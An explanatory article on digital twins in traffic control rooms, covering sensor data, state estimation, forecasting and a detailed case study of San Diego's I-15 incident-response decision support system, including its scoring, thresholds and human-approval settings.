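# Digital twins in traffic and rail control rooms: reliability, validation and human oversight

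## What a digital twin does in a traffic control room

In road and rail operations, a digital twin is a computer model of a network that uses live data to match the real network's current state, and that informs or makes decisions about it. Some control rooms, the staffed centres that monitor and run a network, use a digital twin to estimate current conditions, forecast the next 15 to 60 minutes and compare possible responses to an incident. Operators in these rooms confirm what has happened and usually make the final decision on what the software proposes.

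Suppose that at 7:40 on a weekday morning a lorry and two cars collide on a three-lane motorway, blocking two lanes. In the next ten minutes the operator has to find the crash on a camera, alert the emergency services, close the lanes on the overhead signs and slow the approaching traffic. Much of this is routine. Egis, a company with 15 road control centres, lists sign messages, lane closures and coordination with emergency services in its job description for future incident managers.

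The harder decision is whether to send drivers onto the parallel road. If the lanes reopen in a quarter of an hour, a diversion may clog a town needlessly. If they stay shut for an hour and the operator waits, the queue may grow back past the last exit that drivers could have used. The right choice depends on how many vehicles are already on the motorway, how many more are coming, how much room the parallel road has and how many drivers will follow a sign. Sensors measure only part of this and can't measure the next half hour, so operators use the model to estimate the rest.

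### Model, shadow and twin

One common classification sorts these systems by the direction of data flow. Kritzinger and Karner (2018) distinguished digital models, digital shadows and digital twins in *Digital Twin in manufacturing*, and found plenty of literature on models and shadows but little on twins. Soni, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) applied the distinction to roads in *State of the Art of Digital Twins for Road Infrastructure*, a study for the Conference of European Directors of Roads.

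A digital model, such as a junction that an engineer builds in software from last year's traffic counts, has no live data. A digital shadow receives live data automatically but sends nothing back. Soni and colleagues give the example of a public transport network whose vehicle positions and passenger loads continuously update a virtual copy. A digital twin receives live data and also sends decisions back.

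In a control room, it makes more sense to read "both ways" broadly and include systems that act through an operator, because their output still affects what happens on the road. Soni and colleagues include decision support in their definition for roads, and describe an operator who changes message signs based on the live picture. On the strictest reading, a change in the virtual copy must automatically change the real thing, so a system that needs an operator's approval for every proposal would be only a shadow.

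Suppliers use the term even more loosely. Schweiger and Barth (2023), in *Properties and Characteristics of Digital Twins*, collected 90 definitions from company websites, mostly those of Swiss industrial firms. Only 31 mentioned synchronisation with the real object, 8 mentioned a data link and 6 a two-way link. Researchers also use the term loosely. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin AI*, give Google's map service as a familiar example of a digital twin, but they describe a constantly updated mirror, which is a digital shadow.

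Most road systems called digital twins have fairly basic capabilities. *Behavior-Grounded Lane Representation Learning for Multi-Task Traffic Digital Twins* (2026) describes existing frameworks as "predominantly observational". Soni and colleagues found that European road operators had basic digital representations without real-time data, but this finding came from a workshop with only three road operators, supplemented by interviews. A buyer therefore learns little from the term "digital twin" and has to ask which data the system receives, how often it receives them, and how its output is used.

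### From the sensor to the road sign

*Digital Twins for Intelligent Intersections* (Bagabaldo and Hackl, 2025) reviews 85 articles and describes five typical layers of a digital twin: data acquisition, communication, processing, modelling and visualisation. These layers end at the operator's screen, but in a control room they are followed by a decision and then by the operation of roadside equipment. An error can enter at any of these stages.

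The digital twin starts with data from sensors. The most common sensor on motorways is the loop detector, a wire coil in the road surface that registers vehicles passing over it. It measures the vehicle count and the occupancy, which is the share of time a vehicle is over the loop. Cameras, radar and position reports from phones or connected vehicles provide more data. After the crash, occupancy rises at the detectors upstream and the count falls at those downstream.

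The next step is to clean the detector data, which contains many errors. de Souza (2019), in *Freeway Loop Detector Data Reconciliation Based on Vehicle Conservation*, reports that on 2 January 2019 California's motorway monitoring system rated 70% of its detectors as healthy. Even working loops miscount by about 3%. Software commonly replaces bad readings with moving averages, historical values or readings from neighbouring detectors. This is reasonable in ordinary traffic, but after a crash, historical values show normal traffic where the crash has disrupted it.

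The software uses the cleaned data to estimate current conditions across the whole network, including the stretches without sensors. This is called state estimation, which van Erp, Knoop and colleagues (2020), in *Estimation of the Change in Cumulative Flow over Probe Trajectories*, describe as inferring the traffic state from incomplete and inaccurate information. It produces figures such as the number of vehicles on each stretch and their speed.

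A forecast also requires an estimate of travel demand, meaning how many people will set out, from where, to where and when. Detectors count vehicles but do not record destinations, and many patterns of trips produce the same counts. Software therefore usually starts from a historical table of origins and destinations and adjusts it until the simulated counts resemble the measured ones. The effect of the diversion depends on these destinations, because a driver going 50 kilometres further needs the parallel road but one who planned to leave before the crash site does not.

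The software forecasts traffic using simulation or machine learning. It first forecasts what will happen with no intervention (the do-nothing scenario), which serves as the baseline. It then forecasts the effect of each candidate response plan, a coordinated set of actions such as new signal timings, sign messages and ramp metering rates (how fast signals on the slip roads release vehicles). It scores each plan against the baseline, for instance by total delay. A control loop of this kind was used on Interstate 15 in San Diego.

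Because a plan's score is the difference between two forecasts, some errors cancel. If the model has 5% too little traffic everywhere, both forecasts predict too little congestion, and the ranking of the plans may still be correct. An error in the share of drivers who obey a diversion sign does not cancel, because it affects only the plans that include a diversion.

Then the operator approves, changes or rejects the proposal, sometimes using information that the sensors don't detect, such as a police officer's warning that a side street is about to close. Approved commands go to signs, signals and ramp meters. Drivers react, the sensors register the reaction, and the cycle repeats. Errors can arise at this stage too. If a sign fails to change and no confirmation comes back, the next forecast will include a diversion that no driver has seen.

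### Keeping the count right

State estimation rests on a piece of bookkeeping. On a stretch of road between two detectors, with no ramps in between, vehicles neither appear nor vanish. If N(t) is the number of vehicles on the stretch at time t, then

N(t+1) = N(t) + inflow − outflow

where inflow and outflow are the vehicles that enter and leave during one time step. Roncoli, Bekiaris-Liberis and Papageorgiou (2015), in *Highway traffic state estimation using speed measurements*, applied the same rule, with extra terms for ramps, to 400 metres of Interstate 80 in California, in 50-metre segments and five-second steps.

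The rule is exact, but errors in the detector counts add up over time. In a hypothetical example, a stretch of road holds 150 vehicles, and 60 enter and 60 leave every minute, so the true number stays at 150. If the entry detector undercounts by 5%, it registers 57 vehicles a minute while the exit detector correctly registers 60. The model's total then falls by three vehicles a minute, from 150 to minus 30 after an hour, although the road still holds 150.

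van Erp and colleagues call this the cumulative error problem, and it is not a textbook curiosity. On a stretch of US 101 in California, de Souza found that on most days of 2018 the counts upstream of a bottleneck exceeded those downstream by about 5%, an error as large as the invented one but in the other direction. Raw counts there produced clearly inconsistent densities. Other work that de Souza cites found negative numbers of vehicles, or more vehicles than would fit on the road.

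The remedy is to compare the model regularly with some other measurement and to move it part of the way towards that measurement:

new estimate = prediction + gain × (measurement − predicted measurement)

The predicted measurement is what the sensor would read if the prediction were right. The gain, in this simple case a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves toward the actual measurement. Suppose an independent source gives the true number of vehicles on the hypothetical stretch, 150, every five minutes. After the first five minutes, the model's count has wrongly fallen by 15 to 135. With a gain of 0.5, the new estimate is 135 + 0.5 × (150 − 135) = 142.5.

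Roncoli and colleagues chose the gain with the Kalman filter, a widely used method. For a single quantity measured directly, the gain is P / (P + R), where P is the variance of the prediction's error and R is the variance of the measurement's error. If the prediction and the measurement each have a typical error of 20 vehicles, each variance is 400 and the gain is 400 / (400 + 400), or 0.5. If the measurement's typical error is 40 vehicles instead, the gain falls to 400 / (400 + 1,600), or 0.2, and the estimate stays closer to the prediction.

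This limits the drift but does not end it. In the example, the model loses another 15 vehicles before each correction. With a gain of 0.5, the shortfall levels off at 30 vehicles just before a correction and 15 just after it. With a gain of 0.2, it levels off at 75 and 60. The drift persists because the detector always misses one vehicle in twenty, whereas the ideal case that Roncoli and colleagues set out assumes random errors that average zero. An engineer has good reason to suspect a biased sensor when the difference between the actual and predicted measurements has the same sign hour after hour.

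De Souza tried to correct the bias directly by estimating a correction factor for every detector, while ruling out impossible numbers of vehicles. In simulated traffic, where the true values were known, the method recovered the total flow at the test station almost exactly, but its estimate of the number of vehicles on the road was still off by about 10% on average. That estimate could not be checked on the real motorway, where the true number was unknown. The method also uses one detector as the reference for all the others, so an error in that detector would spread to the rest.

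Independent measurements also have weaknesses. A vehicle that reports its position can be used to correct the vehicle count. If it enters a road as the thousandth vehicle and nobody overtakes, it should also leave as the thousandth, and any difference is accumulated error. On a road with several lanes, overtaking can also cause a difference, and van Erp and colleagues set out to reduce this problem.

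Small samples can also make estimates unreliable. In one case in *Real-time Estimation of Vehicle Counts on Signalized Intersection Approaches* (2020), only 6 of 65 arrivals were reporting vehicles. Scaling up from so few can greatly inflate the error, so the paper sets a minimum for the assumed share of reporting vehicles. With this minimum, the estimate was off by 2 vehicles, compared with 10 when the calculation used estimated total counts.

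*SelectLight* (2026), a method for choosing signal plans, corrects its modelled queues when a downstream detector recognises a vehicle seen earlier. If a detection area stays empty while the model shows vehicles waiting there, it moves those vehicles to the other lanes they could have taken.

### Simulated and learned forecasts

Once the software has a usable estimate of current traffic, it can predict how that traffic will develop. A microscopic simulation moves each vehicle separately, using rules for following the car in front, changing lanes and choosing a route. Coarser simulations treat traffic as a flow and track only densities and speeds. Both kinds require a description of the road, the signal timings, the demand and behavioural parameters. Engineers calibrate the parameters by adjusting them until the output matches observed traffic, then validate the result against data they did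 not use for calibration.

A learned forecast skips most of this. A program finds patterns in an archive of past measurements and uses them to project today's readings forward. The archive must be long and representative, but once trained, the program usually runs fast. It is uncertain how well such a program will work on data from another place. Soni and colleagues cite a review of methods for predicting the condition of road surfaces, in which the same algorithm could do well on one dataset and badly on another. The same caution applies to any program that a control room takes over from another city, although the review covered pavements rather than traffic.

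The two approaches differ most on actions that nobody has tried. An engineer can add a diversion to a simulation, run it and read off the queues on the parallel road. The simulation infers those queues from its rules for driver behaviour, which can be its weakest part. Lieu's *Traffic Estimation Prediction System*, an article on two early American systems, noted that their models of departure times, route choice and switching en route had been calibrated with limited laboratory data. A simulation will produce an answer about an untried diversion whether or not drivers would behave as its rules assume.

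A program that learns to forecast only from past records has no examples of an action that operators have never tried. The records can also mislead it about actions they do contain. Operators order diversions on the worst mornings, so diversions and long delays occur together, and a program that learns only this association may forecast that a diversion makes delays worse. The records are a better guide to what happens when operators do nothing, provided that earlier operators left enough similar incidents alone.

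Some methods combine machine learning with physical equations or simulation. Su and colleagues describe neural networks whose training penalises violations of known physical equations, and learning from simulation output as well as sensor data. For traffic, the conservation rule is an obvious candidate for such a constraint. Training on simulated incidents supplies examples of untried actions, but it also builds the simulator's assumptions about drivers into the learned model. With any of these methods, the error tends to grow with the forecast horizon, and tests such as those in Melbourne and Dublin measure by how much.

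### Information, recommendation and automatic action

The harm an error causes depends on how the control room uses the output. In the invented example of the stretch with 180 lost vehicles, the same wrong number can cause quite different harm.

When the model only provides information, the operator sees a map that shows less traffic on the motorway than there is. The operator can correct this impression by checking a camera. If nobody checks, the operator reacts late, or a public sign shows a travel time that drivers soon find to be wrong.

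When the software recommends an action, an error in its vehicle count is harder to notice. If the model contains too few vehicles, it underestimates the delay from doing nothing and may rank waiting above a diversion. The operator sees the ranking and perhaps the predicted delay, but the screen may not show the vehicle count behind them. To object, the operator would have to question that count while also managing the incident. People also tend to accept automated suggestions without enough checking, which is known as automation bias. Requiring approval therefore protects the road only to the extent that the person approving has the time and means to find the error.

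When the system acts automatically, no operator checks the estimated count first. If the count were too low, a ramp meter using it would let more vehicles onto a motorway that was already full, and would continue until another sensor reading, a built-in limit or an operator stopped it. The system therefore needs safeguards in place beforehand, including minimum and maximum metering rates, a check for impossible counts, and a return to fixed timings when data fail.

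The harm a wrong action causes depends as much on how far its effects reach, how quickly someone can reverse it and how soon anyone would notice as on whether a person or the system took it. More automation therefore does not always mean a larger loss. An automated ramp signal that stays red a few seconds too long does little harm, whereas an operator who follows a bad recommendation and closes a motorway can do a great deal.

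### The traffic prediction systems of the 1990s

Most of this chain existed before the word "twin" became popular. In 1994 the US Federal Highway Administration began a research project on traffic estimation and prediction systems, which were meant to run in control rooms and supply forecasts for signals, message signs and route advice. Lieu (2003) describes the project's history in *A Roadmap for the Research, Development and Deployment of Traffic Estimation*. In October 1995 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Texas at Austin each won a contract to build a prototype. They delivered DynaMIT and DYNASMART-X three years later.

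Both prototypes combined simulation with live data, estimated demand as well as traffic conditions, and corrected their own state as measurements arrived. Like digital twins, they used live data to make forecasts and advise operators and drivers, though nobody called them that. Lieu's article presenting them also listed issues that remain unresolved, including gaps in sensor coverage, the difficulty of obtaining data on how origins and destinations vary over the day, and how large a margin of error a control room could accept.

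The promised benefits were calculated by the model. In a hypothetical case on the Interstate 35W corridor in Fort Worth, the Texas team simulated a 20-minute incident that removed 75% of a motorway link's capacity. The average travel time rose from 25 minutes to 29.4. Diversion advice on message signs reduced it to 24.7 minutes, and combining diversion with new signal timings and centrally chosen routes reduced it to 14. This is far below the 25 minutes of a normal morning, so much of the gain must have come from optimising signals and routes together in the simulation rather than from handling the incident better.

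For the field the agency planned a ladder of four tests, which Lieu describes:

- archived data, with the output left unused;
- live data, with the output still unused, an arrangement now often called shadow mode;
- a closed loop in which a traffic simulator stands in for the road and responds to the system's advice;
- live data in the control room, with operators adjusting the controls in response to the predictions.

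The test bed in Orange County, California, lacked real-time data and resources were short, so the evaluators completed only the first stage of testing, using five days of archived data. The agency moved the live tests to a later phase and planned to work with partners in Houston, Los Angeles, Virginia and Maryland. Its *Traffic Analysis Tools Program* later reported field tests of both systems in control rooms. Full closed-loop tests on a real road were to wait until the predictions were useful enough for operators to act on.

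## San Diego's Interstate 15 and the choice of responses to incidents

Interstate 15 links Escondido and Poway with San Diego and carries 194,000 to 292,000 vehicles on a weekday, depending on the section. From 2013, a group of public agencies ran a live simulation of 21 miles of the motorway and the parallel roads to choose responses to crashes and unusual congestion. This project and one in Dallas were the two federal demonstrations of integrated corridor management, which means running a motorway, the roads beside it and the public transport along it as one system.

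Caltrans, the state transport department, runs the corridor's motorway, ramp meters and message signs. The cities of San Diego, Poway and Escondido run most of the signals on the parallel roads, so diverting motorway traffic sends it onto streets that Caltrans does not control. The San Diego Association of Governments (SANDAG), the regional planning body, led the project.

The agencies called their software a decision support system rather than a digital twin, but it had the whole chain described above, from live data and state estimation to forecasts and commands for roadside equipment. Dion and Skabardonis (2015) describe its design and its operation up to June 2015 in *San Diego I-15 Demonstration Integrated Corridor Management System*. Their research programme, PATH at the University of California, Berkeley, advised the project on scoring and on the rules for triggering responses, so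 this is an insiders' account, though it records the faults in some detail.

It took time to agree on what the software should do. A consultant wrote 1,007 requirements, which a review reduced to 127, and SANDAG's *San Diego I-15 Test Bed for Integrated Corridor Management* (2015) lists performance requirements as the hardest for the consultant to deliver. It is easier to require that a system forecast delay than to specify how much error the forecast may have, a question also left open in the prototypes of the 1990s.

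The agencies introduced the system in steps. In March and April 2013 operators received notices of events but did not have to respond. In May and June they practised authorising commands, but the software did not carry them out on the road. These first four months were a form of shadow mode. The system began to change signs and signals in July. Final tests ran until February 2014, and official operation began in March.

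### From a deviation to a response plan

New data arrived every minute from detectors, signals, ramp meters, message signs and incident reports. The motorway had enough detectors, but the parallel roads did not. The team first picked 14 junctions for better detection, but found that the simulation needed more. It then chose 49, enough to capture 80% to 85% of the trips in the corridor, before cutting the list to 39, which captured 73% and cost 30% less. It later added junctions at the ends of the motorway ramps. Competing work at Caltrans delayed completion until late 2014 or early 2015. As a result, for much of the first year the model had its weakest data on the roads that would receive diverted traffic.

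Every 15 minutes the software checked whether traffic differed significantly from what was normal for that day and time. It compared speeds with the speed limit where demand was below the road's capacity, and with past speeds where demand exceeded capacity, so that the usual morning queue did not count as an event. The team could adjust how large a difference counted as an event, and in May 2014 it lowered the threshold for comparisons with past speeds from 15 to 10 miles per hour. Events could also come from the highway patrol's dispatch system or from an operator.

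An operator then confirmed the event. The simulation used the blocked lanes and expected duration from the event record, so a wrong estimate of when the lanes would reopen affected every forecast that followed.

After confirmation, the software looked for equipment it could use. Signs showing an alert about an abducted child, signals under repair and signals that a city had withdrawn were unavailable. If nothing was available, the process stopped. *Elements of Business Rules and Decision Support Systems within Integrated Corridor Management* (2017), from the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), describes the series of memoranda in which the agencies had agreed the conditions for using each other's equipment.

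The strength of the response depended on the event's impact and on traffic demand. For a minor incident on a weekend, the software's options were limited to small changes, such as a slightly faster ramp meter. It reserved aggressive responses, such as using a sign to divert drivers from the motorway to Pomerado Road, for high-impact incidents in moderate or heavy traffic and medium-impact incidents in heavy traffic.

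To build a diversion, the software searched outward from the incident for alternative routes and ranked them by congestion, distance, available signals and position relative to the queue. It then combined routes with signal timings, ramp metering rates and sign messages that the agencies had approved beforehand. FHWA's *Integrated Corridor Management (ICM) Program* (2019) puts the number of possible combinations at well over a million, but the system considered only a much smaller set.

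The rules also included local knowledge that traffic counts would not show. Diversions past schools raised safety concerns, so the team allowed routes near schools only from July 2014, during the summer holidays.

The software simulated the next 60 minutes under each plan and under the do-nothing scenario, then recommended the plan with the best score. If the score was high enough and the agencies approved, commands went to the signals, ramp meters and signs. At the next check the software kept the plan or looked for another one.

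### Estimating the next hour's demand

The simulation program was Aimsun Online, which its maker, Transport Simulation Systems, had previously supplied for the M30 urban motorway in Madrid. The program modelled every vehicle in the San Diego corridor separately, so it needed an estimate of where drivers would be going over the next hour.

The software started from a library of trip patterns built from at least a year of detector data, with one pattern for each quarter-hour of 11 types of day, including Mondays, rainy weekdays and Christmas. If live traffic resembled the historical pattern, the simulation used that pattern. Otherwise, it estimated demand for the first 15 minutes from live data and scaled the historical pattern up or down by a single factor for the other 45.

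Scaling all trips by a single factor can correct the total but still get the destinations wrong. Suppose the historical pattern has 10,000 trips in a quarter-hour, of which 2,000 go to the area around a stadium. On a match day there are 11,000 trips, and the extra 1,000 all go to the stadium. Scaling everything by 1.1 gives the right total but sends only 2,200 trips to the stadium area instead of 3,000. A diversion past the stadium would then perform better in the simulation than on the road.

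The calculation also took time: about 2 minutes to project the detector readings, up to 10 to estimate the trips, and less than 3 to simulate the alternatives. Because the agencies wanted a new evaluation every 5 minutes, the software used each trip pattern for three evaluations in a row. In Dion and Skabardonis's example, an estimate starts at 7:45 and is ready at 8:00, when work begins on the one for 8:15. On that schedule, a surge in demand that begins at 7:46 cannot enter the trip pattern until 8:15, though an operator watching a camera might notice it half an hour earlier.

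The system later compared its forecasts with detector measurements, and a web page showed simulated and observed travel times side by side. The team could therefore check the forecast for what operators actually did, but not the forecasts for plans they did not carry out or, when they did act, the forecast for doing nothing. Every score depended on two forecasts, one for a plan and one for doing nothing, so the team could check at most one of them against measurements.

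### How the system scored a plan

The score was the percentage by which a plan would reduce delay compared with doing nothing:

score = 100 × (delay if nothing is done − delay with the plan) / delay if nothing is done

Doing nothing always scored zero, and a negative score meant that the plan would make delay worse. The calculation counted the delay to people rather than to vehicles. For each stretch of road it was

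person-delay = (O₁V₁ + O₂V₂ + O₃V₃ + O₄V₄) × average delay per vehicle

where V is the number of vehicles and O the average number of people in each, for cars with only a driver, cars with passengers, lorries and buses. Suppose that 1,000 cars with only a driver, 200 cars with an average of 2.5 people, 50 lorries with one person each and 10 buses with 40 people each all lose six minutes. The 1,260 vehicles carry 1,950 people, who lose 195 hours between them. The buses make up less than 1% of the vehicles but account for about a fifth of the delay, so a plan that keeps buses moving scores well.

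Before adopting this form of score, the team used the change in person-hours and then a scale from 0 to 100, but users had trouble relating these numbers to any real improvement.

In one example, the system predicted that a crash near Westview Parkway would block four northbound lanes for three hours, and it generated five response plans. Each plan's score was the percentage by which it would reduce delay. Plan D scored highest, at 0.29, while plans B and E scored −5.20 and −3.87, meaning they would have increased delay.

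The example shows the value of simulating a plan before using it, since two responses that looked reasonable appeared harmful in the simulation. It also shows that ranking first can mean little. A gain of 0.29% is far too small to rely on in a traffic forecast, and the ranking did not reflect the plans' effects in the last two hours of the three-hour closure because the forecast covered only 60 minutes.

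Later minutes of the forecast are less certain, so the team could also give each quarter-hour a different weight:

weighted delay = W₁D₁ + W₂D₂ + W₃D₃ + W₄D₄

where D₁ to D₄ are the delays in the four quarter-hours and the weights add up to 1. In the report's example, the first quarter-hour gets only 20%, because a plan needs time to take effect, and the second gets 40%. The third and fourth get 20% and 10%. These add up to 90%, so one of the printed weights is presumably wrong.

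Such weights can hide harm that comes late. Suppose that doing nothing causes 100 person-hours of delay in every quarter-hour. A diversion changes nothing in the first quarter-hour, saves 10 person-hours in each of the next two, and adds 15 in the fourth, when the parallel road fills up. Over the whole hour it saves 5 person-hours out of 400, or 1.25%. The printed weights give it a score of 5%, which falls to 3% if the last weight should have been 20%. Discounting an uncertain forecast is reasonable, but here it favours a plan whose harms come after its benefits.

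### Why the scored area shrank

At first, the score covered every road in the corridor. A plan that helped drivers around one crash made little difference to the total, so its score was tiny. Operators thought such plans would help little and often ignored them.

The team responded by counting only part of the network. The software drew a box around the incident and included every road inside it. For an aggressive response, the default box reached 3 miles to either side, 2 miles downstream and apparently 6 miles upstream, where the queue would form. Outside the box, the software added only roads whose level of service, a letter grade for congestion, differed between the plan and doing nothing, along with the stretches that linked these roads to the box. Every plan for the same incident used the same set of roads.

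This made the scores larger without making the plans better. Suppose an incident would cause 10,000 person-hours of delay across the corridor if operators did nothing, 1,250 of them inside the box, and a plan saves 100, all inside the box. The plan scores 1% when the software counts the whole corridor and 8% when it counts only the box. An operator who reads "8%" as the improvement for the corridor overestimates the benefit eightfold.

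Using the smaller area was a reasonable way to compare plans for the same incident, because their scores shared a denominator. But it made a fixed threshold harder to interpret, because the same saving could pass in a small area and fail in a large one. The team also changed the area while the system was running. In May 2014 it reduced the area's reach to either side, and in June it extended the area for aggressive responses to 5 miles downstream and 15 miles upstream to capture long queues. An 8% score in early June therefore did not necessarily mean the same as an 8% score in July.

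Because of the letter grades, the score also missed changes in delay outside the box that were too small to alter a road's grade. Suppose the plan that saves 100 person-hours inside the box also adds one person-hour of delay on each of 60 roads outside it, without changing any road's grade. The net saving is 40 person-hours, but the plan is scored as saving 100. The score would also miss small benefits spread over many roads, but a diversion is more likely to spread out delays, because it turns one queue on the motorway into extra traffic on many local streets.

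### Few plans passed the threshold

A plan had to reach a minimum score before the system would carry it out. The team started with a cautious threshold of 25% and lowered it to 18% on 7 May 2014, 8% two weeks later, 7% in March 2015 and 6% in May 2015. Even so, most scores lay between −5 and +5, and the agencies carried out very few plans.

The response to a crash in Escondido on 25 March 2015 was typical. The system produced plans at 8:34, 8:38, 8:56, 9:00 and 9:23, and five more by 10:32. The 8:38 plan scored 3.9 and the 9:00 plan scored 1.4. The threshold at the time was 7%, so the system carried out none of the ten plans.

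Three periods from the operating record show how much work the software did for so few actions:

| Period | Events in Caltrans's own system | Congestion events found by the new system | Events that led to planning | Evaluations, including do-nothing | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–14 November 2014 | 55 | 39 | 19 | 138 | 8% |
| 28 February–13 March 2015 | 131 | 194 | 61 | 315 | 7% from 2 March |
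| 2–15 May 2015 | 144 | 166 | 39 | 209 | 6% |

The first period lasted one week, and the others lasted two weeks each. The second period was also part of a three-month trial in which the team changed the settings so that the system would respond to more low-impact events. The table shows the number of events for which the system planned a response, whether or not it carried one out.

The low scores may have causes other than faults in the system. During major incidents, Caltrans could open the motorway's toll lanes to all drivers free of charge, which Dion and Skabardonis think probably reduced the need for diversions onto other roads. Many drivers also preferred to stay on the motorway. In a survey before the launch, 56% of morning travellers and 53% of afternoon travellers said they would not take another route if an incident caused heavy congestion. A diversion plan can't achieve much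 when few drivers will divert, so recommending no action may be right.

The reason for lowering the threshold is more troubling. Few plans were passing, and *Integrated Corridor Management (ICM) Demonstration Sites*, a US Department of Transportation fact sheet, says the team wanted to deploy more plans and measure their effects. This is sensible for an experiment, since a plan's effects can't be measured unless it is deployed. But the decision was not based on evidence that the forecasts were accurate enough to justify a lower threshold.

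Choosing the plan with the best of several uncertain scores also makes the chosen plan look better than it is. Suppose five plans would have no effect, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The highest of the five scores would average about 3.5%. At least one plan would pass a threshold of 8% in about one such set in 50, and a threshold of 6% in about one in nine.

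The 3-point figure is invented, and the real error may have been smaller or larger. But if it was close to that, most of San Diego's scores could have fallen between −5 and +5 even if the plans had made no difference. One easy test is to simulate the do-nothing case twice, with different random choices by the simulated drivers, and score one run against the other. Any difference is noise, and a useful threshold has to be well above it.

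Some team members were very reluctant to go below 6% because they feared that frequent responses would disrupt the corridor's intended operation. Each time signal timings change, the signals need time to settle into the new pattern, and drivers on side streets may wait longer. One of the project's lessons is to change signal timings no more than once every 15 minutes, so that each plan has time to take full effect.

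### When a real drop in traffic looked like a broken sensor

In November 2014 the team discovered that the system had been discarding some of its most important data. The detector readings came through PeMS, the performance measurement system for California's motorways, which also checked whether each detector was working. A very low count is a common sign of a fault, but a working detector just beyond a crash also records one because few vehicles are getting past. PeMS often classed these readings as faulty, and the response system then replaced them with historical data.

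As a result, the model showed normal traffic beyond the crash. Dion and Skabardonis report that this caused large, sudden swings in the scores.

A simplified calculation with invented flows shows how. Suppose 6,000 vehicles an hour approach a crash that lets only 2,000 an hour through, and the model takes the flow past the crash from the next detector downstream. Over an hour, the queue grows from zero to 4,000 vehicles, with an average of 2,000 waiting, so the delay is 2,000 vehicle-hours. Other roads in the scored area add 500, bringing the total delay with no response to 2,500 vehicle-hours.

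Now suppose that a diversion takes 500 vehicles an hour off the motorway. The queue grows to 3,500, which makes 1,750 vehicle-hours. Adding the 500 on other roads and another 25 for the diverted drivers gives 2,275. With one person per vehicle and equal weights for every quarter-hour, the plan scores

100 × (2,500 − 2,275) / 2,500 = 9%

That is enough to pass the 8% threshold in force at the time. If PeMS rejects the reading of 2,000 and the system substitutes the usual 6,000, the queue disappears from the model. Doing nothing now costs only the 500 vehicle-hours on other roads, and the diversion raises this to 525:

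100 × (500 − 525) / 500 = −5%

The same plan now looks like a mistake instead of a clear improvement, although nothing has changed on the road. If the next reading is slightly higher and PeMS accepts it, the score jumps back to 9%. In San Diego, detector readings affected the simulation mainly through the demand estimate, so the real swings in the score would have differed in size and may have gone in either direction.

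The data quality check caused this error by treating an unusual reading as a wrong one. Checking occupancy as well as the count would not have solved the problem, because both are low whether a detector is dead or the road is empty. Other evidence could distinguish the two cases. After a crash, several detectors in a row report low flow at the same time, traffic upstream slows down, and the vehicles missing downstream accumulate in the queue, as the conservation rule requires. The system also had a confirmed event at that location. To fix the error, the team changed the system so that it no longer discarded low counts.

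By then the agencies had been running the system officially for about eight months, and for most of that time their representatives had met every week to review its events and settings. In these reviews they found other faults. In April 2014 the team corrected an error in the score calculation. In the autumn it found that when a second incident occurred while a plan was running, the system sometimes dealt only with the newer incident, so the team extended the minimum running time of a plan from 15 to 22 minutes.

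An operator on duty was much less likely to find such a fault. The recommendation came with a score, but the operator could not tell from a score of −5 that one of the readings behind it was last year's traffic. A sudden jump in the score might have aroused suspicion, but scores also change for good reasons, such as a lane reopening.

### When silence became consent

A plan usually involved several agencies' equipment, and each agency had to approve its part. If one refused, the system rejected the whole plan or put it on hold. This avoided partial responses, such as a sign sending drivers onto a road whose signals were still set for ordinary traffic.

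An operator might also fail to answer. For each type of equipment, the agencies could choose among four settings:

- unavailable, so that no plan could include it;
- automatic approval, without asking an operator;
- deny on timeout, so that a request without an answer counted as a refusal;
- approve on timeout, so that a request without an answer counted as consent.

The length of the wait was adjustable, and Dion and Skabardonis give five minutes as an example. The system started with "deny on timeout" to make sure operators reviewed every recommendation. In March 2014, the month official operation began, the team switched to "approve on timeout". USDOT explains that within a few months of deployment the agencies were comfortable enough with the system to make this change.

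The effect can be large even when operators are conscientious. Suppose that a plan needs approval from five agencies, that nobody objects to it, and that each operator independently has a 90% chance of answering in time. All five will answer in time in 0.9⁵, or 59%, of cases. In the other 41%, at least one agency has not answered, so the plan fails under the first rule and goes ahead under the second.

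There was a good case for the change, even though it made a required review optional. A traffic plan loses value when it is delayed, and operators are busiest during serious incidents, when a coordinated response is most useful. If one absent operator in Poway can block a plan for the entire corridor, the system may fail during those incidents.

The other main safeguard weakened soon afterwards, when the threshold fell from 25% to 8% in May. The data fault persisted until November, so in the meantime a plan with a wrongly inflated score could have gone ahead without anyone looking at it. Few plans reached the threshold, which limited this danger, and the PATH report records no harm from it.

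FHWA later wrote that operators did not refuse plans very often, but that refusals "remain a failsafe in some cases". Its examples of reasons to refuse include a burst water main, children arriving at school and a local power cut.

A low number of refusals is weak evidence of how well the safeguard works. Operators may have rarely refused plans because the plans were good, because few reached them, or because they did not have time to look. Automation bias may also have contributed. Under "approve on timeout", an operator who studies a plan and agrees with it without responding looks the same as one who is away from the desk. To tell them apart, an agency would have to record explicit approvals separately from timeouts and compare both with the number of requests.

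FHWA's examples all involve facts that the model lacks but a local operator could know. Operators could guard against a closed street much better than against a score distorted by a replaced detector reading.

The agencies planned to automate further, with automatic approval in later phases of the system's introduction. In May 2014, World Highways' *California traffic management system using simulation has successful trial* quoted SANDAG's announcement of the United States' first "fully automated" handling of a motorway incident across several kinds of transport. This took place during a coordinated test, with the partner agencies watching. Under the project's recommendations, changes to signals and ramp meters should be automatic, but messages on road signs generally need an operator's approval. FHWA was more cautious in 2019, concluding that heavily automated decision support needed more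 research and testing, and that corridors could benefit without it.

### What became of the system

The agencies kept extending the system after the period the PATH report covers. They had planned to guide diverted drivers back to the motorway with signs that could rotate to show different directions, but had trouble arranging a contract. They chose fixed signs marking lettered routes instead, so that a message on the motorway could tell drivers to follow "Route A". This allowed more diversion routes than the original design. In 2016 the local news site North Coast Current reported that 40 of these signs had been activated as the final piece of the system.

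In June 2016, *San Diego's I-15 integrated corridor management system wins another award* (Stone, 2016) reported that the project had won a California award for operational efficiency for the second time in three years, and praised its day-to-day ability to move traffic. But according to USDOT's later case study, *Demonstrating Integrated Corridor Management in San Diego* (2021), the agencies did not use the system daily and activated it only a few times during the evaluation. It was more helpful during major crashes, sports events and bad weather. There were too few activations for a before-and-after study of delays on the road, so the official estimate of benefits relied mainly on simulation.

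The case study also found that trust in the software and among the agencies took time to develop, and it lists the agencies' improved cooperation as one of the project's main benefits. Caltrans drew on the experience for its Connected Corridors programme, which aims to bring similar systems to other parts of California.

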